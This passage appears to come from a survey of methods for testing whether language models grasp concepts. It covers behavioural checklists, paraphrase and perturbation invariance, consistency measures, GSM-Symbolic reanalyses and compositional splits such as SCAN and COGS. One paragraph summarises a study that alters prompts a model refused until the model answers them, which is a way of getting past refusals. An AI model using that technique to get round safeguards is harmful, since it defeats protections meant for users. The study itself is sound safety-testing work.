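A grid is good at locating failures, but passing every test proves much less, as with contrast sets. Coverage can also be uneven. Of HateCheck's 3,728 cases, 760 test odd spellings, such as missing letters or digits in place of letters. Only 192 test whether a model knows that abuse of objects, individuals or unprotected groups falls outside the definition, and nearly all the shared errors of 2026 occur in those cases. Rows based on language can be hard to transfer to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) drops reclaimed slurs because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalent.

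A checklist's rows also depend on what its writers happen to think of. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, measured this by asking 20 graduate students to test how well ChatGPT recognised people's positions on feminism and climate change. Each student worked for half an hour alone and half an hour with a tool in which a language model suggested related topics. With the tool, they came up with 57.6% more topics, covering 47.7% more distinct areas. Without it, they increasingly returned to areas they had already covered. Yet they found about 11 failures in half an hour either way. The tool also left gaps, and students who used it rarely looked at women in science and engineering.

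Rows can also interact. A model might handle negation and quotation separately but fail when a text contains both. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists such interactions as hard to capture with CheckList. HateCheck's 29 rows can be paired in 406 ways, but most of its tests deliberately isolate one kind of expression.

Templates make a grid look more thorough than it is. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) points out that a model's answers to very similar items rise and fall together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative:

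effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of sentences, m is the number from each template, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two sentences from the same template. Ten templates with 400 sentences each give 4,000 sentences. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 20 independent ones.

A template's wording can also change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded existing templates without changing their meaning and found that bias measurements changed by between -81% and +162%. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which tests models for geographic bias, therefore repeated its questions in four other forms. Neither of the models it rechecked looked less biased under the original wording, which is some evidence that they had not been trained to do well on that wording.

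### Rows from rulebooks and cases from models

Developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, and testers can draw checklist items from them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's checklist of 596 prompts for 225 clauses in its own rulebook. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and the notes on what counts as compliance, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. The team also wrote sample replies, had people label them, and checked that the notes led to the same verdicts. GPT-4o complied with 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%.

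Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". Each clause has fewer than three prompts on average, and a model that broke a clause in a fifth of relevant conversations would still pass three random prompts about half the time.

Other suites get much less human checking. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from three developers' guidelines, and people checked only a small sample. Under one of OpenAI's statements, models should prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The judge models marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though the emergency required it. The low scores for this statement reflect its bad wording.

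In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started from the safety claims in the published documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test 29 of 56 claims in three areas, and the 97 benchmark prompts they used covered 17 of those 29. They then altered the prompts and looked for cases where a model refused the original but answered the altered version. Automatic graders flagged 312 such cases, about 16 times the 19 that human reviewers confirmed. In the rest, either the request had lost its harmful purpose or the model hadn't really complied.

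Models can also write new cases for existing rows. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to do this for the 24 HateCheck rows that don't concern spelling. The new cases were less repetitive, and the hate-speech detector HateBERT did worse on them than on the originals in 13 rows and better in eight. A second model removed about a fifth of the new cases for not fitting their row. In a sample of the rest, people agreed with the label 92.65% of the time, and an expert judged that 88.57% tested what they were supposed to. Quality was lowest in the difficult rows. For example, one case written for the "reclaimed slur" row was "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. The filtering model was trained on MNLI, so it may have learned some of that dataset's shortcuts.

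The blind spots of the model that writes the tests are harder to filter out. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests that language models write for computer code tend to target the kinds of mistakes models make and often miss the kinds humans make. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), a model writes a large set of cases, the method selects the difficult ones, and people identify and verify what those cases have in common.

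"Checklist" now often refers instead to a list of points for grading a single answer. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 688 such points before any answers existed, and two models from different companies marked them with an agreement of 0.75 (1 is perfect). That shows the marking is fairly consistent, but the list could still omit something important. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that such lists don't always improve grading.

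### A checklist for deception

For the invented company, the natural rows are the parts of its intention rule. Each invariance or directional test below changes the story in the first column.

| Part of the rule | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention matters | Steffi honestly but wrongly tells Paul there is no talk: not deceptive | Add that Steffi secretly dislikes philosophy: no change | Steffi knows there is a talk and wants Paul to miss it: becomes deceptive |
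| True words can deceive | Mary hides her date behind a true remark about Valentino's illness: deceptive | She says "I haven't seen him" instead: no change | She also mentions the date: becomes not deceptive |
| Consent matters | Dana asks her friends to give her a false date for her party, and believes it: not deceptive | The party becomes a trip: no change | Dana has begged them never to mislead her: becomes deceptive |
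| Success doesn't matter | Mary tries to mislead John, who already knows about the date: deceptive | John doesn't know and believes her: no change | None, since success alone never changes the answer |

If a directional test counts as passed only when the answer switches as shown, the false-statement rule passes three of the eleven tests, and the cue-word and outcome rules pass five each. A model that calls every story deceptive passes six, including all four invariance tests, so the company shouldn't just add up the passes. A complete row of passes can also be misleading. The outcome rule passes every test of whether true words can deceive, because John is mistaken in exactly the versions that count as deceptive.

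Templates could turn each cell into hundreds of stories with different names, remarks and parties. But someone speaks in all of them, so a model that recognised deception only in words would pass the whole grid. It would then fail on a story about a family who leave their lights on when they go away so that burglars will think they are at home.

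## Paraphrase and perturbation: changes that should not alter the answer

If two versions of a story differ only in ways that don't matter to a concept, a model that has the concept should classify them alike. Invariance tests that reword a story are therefore good at exposing rules that depend on particular words. If a tester replaces "secretly" with "and told nobody" in the deception stories, a model that uses the cue-word rule may change its answer. A model that uses the false-statement or outcome rule will give the same answer after any faithful rewording, because the rewording changes neither what is true nor who ends up mistaken. Such a model can therefore be consistent without having learned the concept.

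### How to measure consistency

Suppose a tester writes N stories in k styles each, such as formal, casual and very short. Let c<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the model classifies story i correctly in style j, and 0 if it doesn't. Common measures include:

- Average accuracy: the mean of all the c<sub>ij</sub>.
- Spread: the model's accuracy in its best style minus its accuracy in its worst. Some testers use the standard deviation across styles instead.
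- Agreement: how often the model gives the same answer to two wordings of the same story.
- Worst-case accuracy: the share of stories that the model gets right in every wording, or (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>.

For example, two models might classify ten stories, each written in three styles. Model A misclassifies the same two stories in every style. Model B also misclassifies two stories in each style, but a different two each time, so it gets six stories wrong once each.

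| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Spread | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 100% | 60% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Right in at least one wording | 80% | 100% |

Average accuracy does not show this difference at all. But A is not clearly the better model. Taking the majority of B's three answers for each story gives the right verdict on all ten, whereas A may be following a shortcut that always fails on the same two.

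Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use the last measure in the table to estimate the knowledge a model has but can't reliably retrieve. This makes some sense for open questions, which are hard to get right by luck. It means very little for a yes-or-no concept, because a model that guesses at random has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three tries.

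In practice too, a model's accuracy can stay stable while many of its answers change. *SecJev* (2026) reports that rewording 100 questions from one computer-security task changed a model's accuracy by one percentage point, yet the model gave the same answer to only 77 of them. Across all the tasks, agreement was between 95% and 98%.

### Models that never change their answer

A model that calls every story deceptive has perfect agreement and no spread, so it passed every invariance test in the deception checklist. A high consistency score is therefore little evidence that a model grasped the concept unless the tester also makes changes that should alter the answer, as in a contrast set.

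A test can combine harmless rewordings with edits that reverse the right answer by using three versions of each story, the original and one of each change. For Mary's misleading reply, the rewording might rename the characters, and the edit might remove her date with Valentino. The model passes a story if it answers the first two versions alike and the third differently. A model that never changes its answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. A model that is wrong about all three versions still passes, so the tester also needs to check accuracy.

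Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, reworded mathematical theorems and asked nine models whether each statement was true. All the theorems were true, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored perfectly. They therefore wrote a false counterpart to each of 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition, and reworded those too. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted every wording of 50% of the true theorems and rejected every wording of 82% of the false counterparts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 74% and 86%. Neither model was answering "true" indiscriminately, but Haiku may lean towards "false" when the wording is unfamiliar, which would raise its score on the false statements.

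Image models can also be too consistent. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they could change what almost any image depicted without changing a network's internal activations, and therefore its answer. This insensitivity would have looked like a strength in a test that only added noise or changed the brightness.

### Rewording facts and theorems

ParaRel, a 2021 collection of factual statements phrased in several ways, was an early test of this kind. According to Faghih and colleagues, it showed that language models of the time often gave inconsistent answers when a factual query was reworded.

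Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions from four benchmarks, then tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, with settings that remove random variation from the answers. Accuracy usually changed by less than five points. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and averaged 89.7% across all the wordings. Its results differed between wordings on 15% of the questions. Some of this variation may come from faulty rewordings, since human checkers agreed that two questions had exactly the same meaning in only 92–98% of the pairs they saw.

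Their most striking figure is that, for up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across the wordings. This figure needs more caution because, on the factual benchmarks, they counted three results: right, wrong and not attempted. The smallest model got 0.0% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, both in the original wording and by majority vote, yet 9.1% of its results changed. All of those changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and giving none, so they don't show whether the model's knowledge was unstable.

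Worst-case accuracy, like contrast consistency, falls as the tester adds versions. If errors were independent across six wordings, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy of 86% on the reworded theorems would give a worst-case score of 40%, and DeepSeek V3's 96.4% would give 80%. Their actual scores were 50% and 82%, so the 32-point gap between them is no larger than the difference in accuracy would produce by itself.

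Thomas and Thomas avoided this problem by counting only the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Haiku for 41.9%. To rule out random slips, they asked most of the models each question eight more times. Haiku reliably failed some rewording of 35.4% of the theorems it had originally got right, so its sensitivity to wording is real. The models in the middle were too close together to rank. Most of the models had to answer "true" or "false" without showing any working, so they might be steadier if allowed to reason first. DeepSeek R1, which did reason first, still failed on 18.4%.

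### Typos and natural rewordings

Different kinds of change can have very different effects. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested 17 kinds, including misspellings, stray capitals, synonyms, passive sentences, negations, casual language and Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore. GPT-4o made about 100 edits of each kind for each of four classification tasks. Human annotators then checked the edits and relabelled the correct answers, because some edits, especially negations, can change them. The team also used 13 of the kinds to test school maths and instruction following.

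Their measure is

U = (100/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> |m<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>|,

where o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model is right about the original and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it is right about the edited version. U counts improvements as well as losses, since a model that becomes right after a harmless rewording was also relying on the wording. Where an edit reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question, a model that never changes its answer scores the worst possible U, 100%. But U can't distinguish a model that is right about both versions from one that is wrong about both.

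On a task about whom a pronoun refers to, natural rewordings changed the results more than typos did:

| Change | Average U of eight models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Spelling | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Capitals | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| Singlish | 15.8% | 2.9% |
| Casual style | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Active to passive voice | 26.2% | 9.5% |

A casual rewrite changes far more of a sentence than a misspelling does, so the table doesn't show that natural changes do more harm per word changed. Turning a sentence into the passive can also make a pronoun harder to interpret. Still, a tester who tries only typos will miss most of the sensitivity that matters to users, who are more likely to rephrase a question than to write it in random capitals.

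The pattern depends on the task. Capitals mattered more when models had to pick out names, where they are a useful clue. They also mattered when models had to follow instructions, partly because models mistook capitals in the instruction for a request about capitalization. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit had been made did not consistently improve its performance.

### School maths with new numbers

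The best-known perturbation test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates and fills each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. The right answer usually changes with the numbers, but the method for finding it doesn't, so a model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version. A second set also adds a clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

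| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models scored more than one standard deviation higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. A model's score also varied from one set of 100 new questions to another. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these results that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

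The variation is unremarkable. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts, points out that if a model has probability p of getting each question right, its score will vary by chance. On 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1 − p)/100). For Gemma 2 9B, with p = 0.791, that is 4.1 percentage points, which is larger than the observed 3.0.

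The drop in accuracy is also less certain than it looked. The reanalysis tested the 25 models individually and found a statistically significant drop in only three and a significant improvement in one. Testing the largest model from each family as a group gave weak evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact, and they concede that their results are not significant if that score is treated as an estimate. But with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

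Some of the new questions were also harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a total of 62 toys becomes a number between 100 and 500. The reanalysis estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template may not represent the rest.

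Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the smaller models with a method that compares each original question with its own variants. Performance changed significantly in eight models. The variants generally used larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Larger numbers could not explain the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model trained for maths, but both drops disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt had a different format. Długosz and colleagues think these two models were relying on patterns from their training data. This conclusion is much narrower than the original one and concerns models that were already old by 2026.

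GPT-5 is much steadier. In the maths part of FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues found that its result changed on an average of 1.6% of questions. The figure was 1% when they replaced names and other details with ones from less familiar regions, and 7% for negations, many of which change the right answer.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clause caused much larger drops, and the 2025 reanalysis found them significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

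*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that such answers are often reasonable, because people don't usually mention a detail unless it matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released these questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the rerun. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that a shop had sold the same items for €12 each last month. With all the clauses, the drops were about as large as in 2024. With only the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance.

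GPT-4o is the most informative of the three, because it was also in the original study. If clearly irrelevant clauses don't change its answers, much of its earlier 32-point drop probably came from clauses that were open to interpretation.

The filter may also have removed some fair questions, because GPT-5.5 needs the skill being tested to decide that a clause is irrelevant. It may have thrown out clauses that mislead models but wouldn't mislead a careful person. A second model, acting as judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Even so, some of the original errors are hard to attribute to unfair questions. For example, when a question gave today's prices, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year and asked what Liam should pay now, OpenAI's o1-preview worked out last year's price.

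### Memorised questions

Perturbation can also reveal that a model has memorised a test. Changing the numbers in a maths problem makes a memorised answer wrong. A model that still gives the old answer has probably recalled it, while one that is out by ten has more likely made an arithmetic mistake.

The change has to be large enough to prevent the model from passing the invariance test by recall. If a model has memorised that the story about Mary and Valentino is deceptive, it may still recall the answer from the plot after the characters are renamed. Removing Mary's date while leaving the rest of the story alone is a better check.

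Writing new questions avoids this problem. GSM1k, from 2024, imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K with fresh questions, which its makers kept private so that they would not leak into training data. If a model has memorised a share m of the old test and gets a share a of everything else right, its scores will be

old test = m + (1 − m)a, and new test = a.

Therefore m = (old − new)/(1 − new). A model that scores 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one would have memorised half of the old test. A small drop from a high score can reflect a lot of memorisation, because the model would have got most of the memorised questions right anyway.

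The formula assumes that the two tests are equally hard, which would be false if the new questions used larger numbers or were written less carefully. If the new questions are harder, most models should do worse on them, including those trained before the old test existed. If only some models do worse, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

### Disagreement that comes from the scoring

A model can also seem inconsistent because the scoring program misreads its answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of what researchers had called prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. Two common scoring methods did badly. One searches the reply for an answer in a fixed format. The other compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed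 options, without using the reply.

Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the replies were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues report a remaining range of 17 points, which is impossible for 12 scores with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of the four openly available models also became much more stable. On maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the model judge, so the improvement came from reading answers properly and didn't require a language model.

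This is convincing about accuracy and rankings, but accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also collected data that can test for this. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The marks were identical across templates for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence that templates hardly matter. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even without rigid scoring. On a set of graduate-level science questions, that share was 48%.

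GPT-4.1-mini was most consistent on SimpleQA, at 88%, but it got only 16% of SimpleQA questions right in Faghih and colleagues' tests. Most of its consistent answers were therefore probably wrong.

Better scoring doesn't remove the sensitivity in the theorem test either, because the models only had to answer "true" or "false". Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, while Thomas and Thomas reworded the statement itself, which is closer to what a test of a concept needs. The scoring objection is strongest against older reports of accuracy changing by tens of points, and much weaker when a model's verdict changes.

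Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to answer options can penalise an option for being oddly worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tries to fix this by rewording each option and keeping the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. This raised the probabilities of right and wrong options by similar amounts, so it doesn't seem to favour wrong ones.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

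An invariance test is valid only if the two versions mean the same thing. Thomas and Thomas used GPT-4o to vary the connecting words in one group of theorems. When people checked 15 of the rewritten theorems, seven were wrong, usually because a one-way "if" had become "if and only if". The test had marked models down for correctly answering "false" to these.

A change should not alter the answer if it leaves the concept being tested unaffected, even if it changes the meaning in other ways. Renaming Mary changes who the story is about but has no bearing on deception. Changing "Steffi told Paul that there was no talk" to "Steffi claimed that there was no talk" is a small edit that does bear on deception, because "claimed" hints that she may not have believed it. A model that becomes less sure that her mistake was honest is reading the sentence well.

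Results also depend on who writes the paraphrases. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) found that models generally do better on their own rewordings than on those of other models, perhaps because a model interprets ambiguous wording the same way when answering as it did when writing. A model that helps write a test may therefore look more consistent than it is.

Thomas and Thomas propose a low-effort check for faulty rewordings. They treat a rewording as suspect if at least six of nine models answer the original question correctly and the reworded one incorrectly. This check caught all seven faulty items. A four-model version flagged four faulty rewordings in 129 groups of questions from MathCheck, a published maths benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because it had given the expected answer to the faulty versions when the other models had not.

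The check can also flag good items. If most of the models have learned the cue-word rule, they will get a deceptive story right when it contains "secretly" and wrong when it contains "and told nobody" instead. The check would then flag the second version as a bad paraphrase, even though that version exposes the shortcut. A person should therefore read each flagged item before deleting it.

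## Compositional splits: new combinations of known parts

A compositional split changes the case itself, rather than only the wording of the story, by combining things the model has met only separately. If a model has learned what lying is, and not just what lying salesmen look like, it should recognise a lying doctor.

### Why recombination counts as evidence

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G that she understands and that could sensibly apply to a. For example, someone who can think that John is happy, and who has the idea of being sad, must be able to think that John is sad. Someone who could apply "happy" only to John would have learned a fixed phrase about him, not the concept of happiness.

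Six years later, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation to argue against neural networks, an argument set out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025). Almost everyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it by supposing that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, so that "John" contributes the same thing to both sentences. They thought human-like systematicity was very unlikely to emerge in a system without such structure.

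*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) summarises the two main replies from connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. One is that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, and the other is that networks with more sophisticated designs can be more systematic than simple ones.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were talking about internal representations, but most modern tests measure only behaviour. Vegner and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. When "concept" means a sorting rule, behaviour is enough to reveal a fault. A model that recognises lying salesmen but not lying doctors has the wrong rule, whatever its representations are like.

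How much a test demands depends on what is new in it. In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished three levels:

- Weak systematicity: handling new sentences in which every word has a grammatical position it also had in training. A learner who has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" can understand "Mary loves John".
- Quasi-systematicity: doing the same when one clause sits inside another.
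- Strong systematicity: handling words in positions they never had in training.

### How to build a split

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A model has to translate each one into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps.

In the best-known split, "jump" appears in the training data only as a one-word command. The other verbs also appear in longer commands, such as "walk twice". The test set contains longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". In a later split, the phrase "around right" appears only in the test set, while the training data include "walk right" and "jump around left".

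SCAN also has a random split, which is much less demanding. Even when it leaves 98% of the commands out of training, each simple command in the test still appears in the training data eight times on average, usually as part of a longer command. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests only weak systematicity.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses English sentences instead. The model translates each sentence into a formula that records who did what to whom. "Hedgehog" is always the subject in the training data, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

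COGS has 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen are lexical, meaning a familiar word appears in a new position, as "hedgehog" does. The other three are structural and involve whole phrases. In one, phrases like "on the plate" describe only objects during training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but subjects in the test ("The cake on the plate burned"). The other two nest phrases or clauses more deeply than in training.

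### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to build such splits without choosing the new combinations by hand. They call the basic pieces atoms and the combinations compounds. A good split has similar atoms in both parts but different compounds. To compare two distributions, they use the Chernoff coefficient

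C<sub>α</sub>(P, Q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup> q<sub>k</sub><sup>1−α</sup>,

where p<sub>k</sub> is item k's share of the training data and q<sub>k</sub> is its share of the test data. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two measures are then

atom divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.5</sub>(training atoms, test atoms),

compound divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.1</sub>(training compounds, test compounds).

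Suppose half of the training stories are about salesmen who lie and half are about doctors who tell the truth. Half of the test stories are about lying doctors and half are about truthful salesmen. The atoms are the two jobs and the two acts, and each makes up 25% of the atoms in both parts. The atom divergence is therefore

1 − 4 × (0.25<sup>0.5</sup> × 0.25<sup>0.5</sup>) = 0.

None of the test compounds occurs in training, so the compound divergence is 1, the highest possible value.

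Now suppose that lying doctors and truthful salesmen each make up 5% of the training stories. The atom divergence is still 0, but the compound divergence falls to

1 − 2 × (0.05<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.9</sup>) ≈ 0.21.

With an exponent of 0.5, it would be 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose the lower exponent because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often.

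CFQ is a dataset that pairs questions about films with database queries. Models did worse on CFQ splits with higher compound divergence.

### New words in old structures

Early results on these splits were poor. Kim and Linzen found that three networks got 96–99% of ordinary held-out sentences right but only 16–35% of the new combinations. When a common noun like "hedgehog" moved from subject to object, the networks scored between 5% and 31%.

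Those scores came from training data with one example sentence for the word. With 100 examples, all still using it as a subject, the scores rose to between 86% and 93%. More examples did not always help. When a common noun appeared in training only as a single word, outside any sentence, and the test used it as a subject, one network improved from 17% to 83% with 100 examples, but the other two scored 0%.

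Some methods raise scores by doing part of the recombining for the model. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, automatically extracted templates with blanks from SCAN's training commands, then replaced the words in the blanks with numbered placeholders. This raised accuracy to 47.8% on the "jump" split and about 20% on "around right". But when a placeholder stands in for "jump", the model receives a familiar pattern, and a separate program puts the verb back afterwards. The score therefore measures the whole system and is weak evidence that the network itself can use "jump" in new ways.

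In 2018, Bastings and colleagues pointed out that the actions in a SCAN answer depend very little on one another, so a model can do well without combining meanings in any interesting way.

Lake and Baroni trained a standard Transformer, the design behind most current language models, to recombine words. Each round of training used a different small made-up language. The network saw some instructions with their answers, then had to answer a new instruction that reused the same words. The words changed meaning from round to round, so memorising their meanings did not help.

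Twenty-five people studied 14 examples in an invented language and then answered ten new questions. They gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. When the network always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling, it got everything right.

The result supports both of the connectionists' replies, since people made many mistakes and a standard network could be highly systematic. But the close match with people is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The network also had far more practice at this kind of task than the participants had in the experiment.

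The same approach reduced errors to below 1% on SCAN and COGS, but those tests focused on new words and new word combinations, not new sentence structures. Transformers have struggled with COGS's structural tasks, as *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) notes.

### Why new structures are harder

Two of the three structural tasks in COGS are poor evidence of whether a model understands the sentences. Their deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so the formulas need variable names that never occur in the training data. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) point out in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that this makes the tasks practically impossible for an ordinary Transformer, even one that understands the sentences. The third task tests phrases like "on the plate" in subjects,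 and an ordinary Transformer scores 0% on it. Researchers have offered four explanations for this score.

**The architecture is unsuitable.** Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, call lexical tasks little more than "smart template filling". They argue that only structural tasks require a model to work out the meaning of a kind of sentence it has never seen. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) likewise concludes that structural tasks need a system designed to build grammatical structures.

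Systems designed for compositional generalization can still fail. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) presents a system that uses grammatical categories and gets every lexical task in COGS right. It scores 0% on subjects with prepositional phrases, because its training never includes attaching such a phrase to a noun before the verb.

**The task is unfair.** *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard for fairness based on a simple learner that breaks each training example into steps and memorises which inputs lead to which output at each step. A training set is fair if it gives this learner every step it will need for the test. A test may put "the hedgehog" in a new position because it has the same logical form as "the baby". But "the cake on the plate" has a different form, so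 the training data must include at least one subject of that form.

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) go further, arguing that the COGS task is not well posed. They found that models do much better once some of the test sentences are in the training data, and that language models which have already seen such subjects elsewhere handle the task easily. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the task is hard. They also argue that a test can be fair without meeting the 2019 standard, though meeting it is enough, because people readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never seen.

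English gives the fairness argument some support. "Him" can be an object but not a subject, so a learner can't assume that whatever follows the verb can also come before it. Nothing in the COGS training data rules out a similar restriction on "the cake on the plate". People know there is no such restriction, but they have heard thousands of varied subjects, whereas the COGS models have seen very few kinds.

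A model that scores 0% on these sentences doesn't have the intended rule, whether or not the test was fair. Fairness matters when explaining why the model failed. If the training data didn't determine the rule, the remedy is better training data, and the failure is little evidence of what the architecture could learn.

**The output format causes some of the errors.** Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) noticed in *ReCOGS* that COGS names each variable after the position of a word in the sentence. Prepositional phrases always come late in the training sentences, so the model never connects them with low-numbered variables. It could therefore understand "The cake on the plate burned" and still be unable to write the formula. To test this, they added filler words such as "um" and moved some objects to the front of their sentences ("The box in the tent Emma was sold"). Accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5%,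 but most of the errors remained.

**The training data contain too few kinds of phrase.** Moisio and colleagues favour this explanation. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases like "a cat on a mat". Training on hundreds of nouns in the same positions gives a model good evidence that nouns are interchangeable, but three kinds of noun phrase give it much less evidence that those are too. Moisio and colleagues call the number of ways to build a given type of expression its type diversity.

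### Testing the last two explanations

Wu and colleagues had also added sentences like "A man painting the spaceship froze", where "painting the spaceship" describes the man just as "on the plate" describes the cake. These sentences introduce a new kind of noun phrase as well as new word positions, so Moisio and colleagues ran a version with the new phrases only in subjects. If the problem were just that nothing resembling "on the plate" ever appears early in a sentence, this version should help about as much. The table shows how often models then correctly interpreted prepositional phrases in subjects.

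| Change to the COGS training data | Wu and colleagues | Moisio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0% |
| Filler words and reordered sentences | 20.5% | not tested |
| "Painting" phrases in subjects and objects | 24.7% | 32.0% |
| "Painting" phrases in subjects only | not tested | 0.2% |
| As in row three, but with the formula label used for "on" phrases | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| As in row four, but with the formula label used for "on" phrases | not tested | 81.8% |

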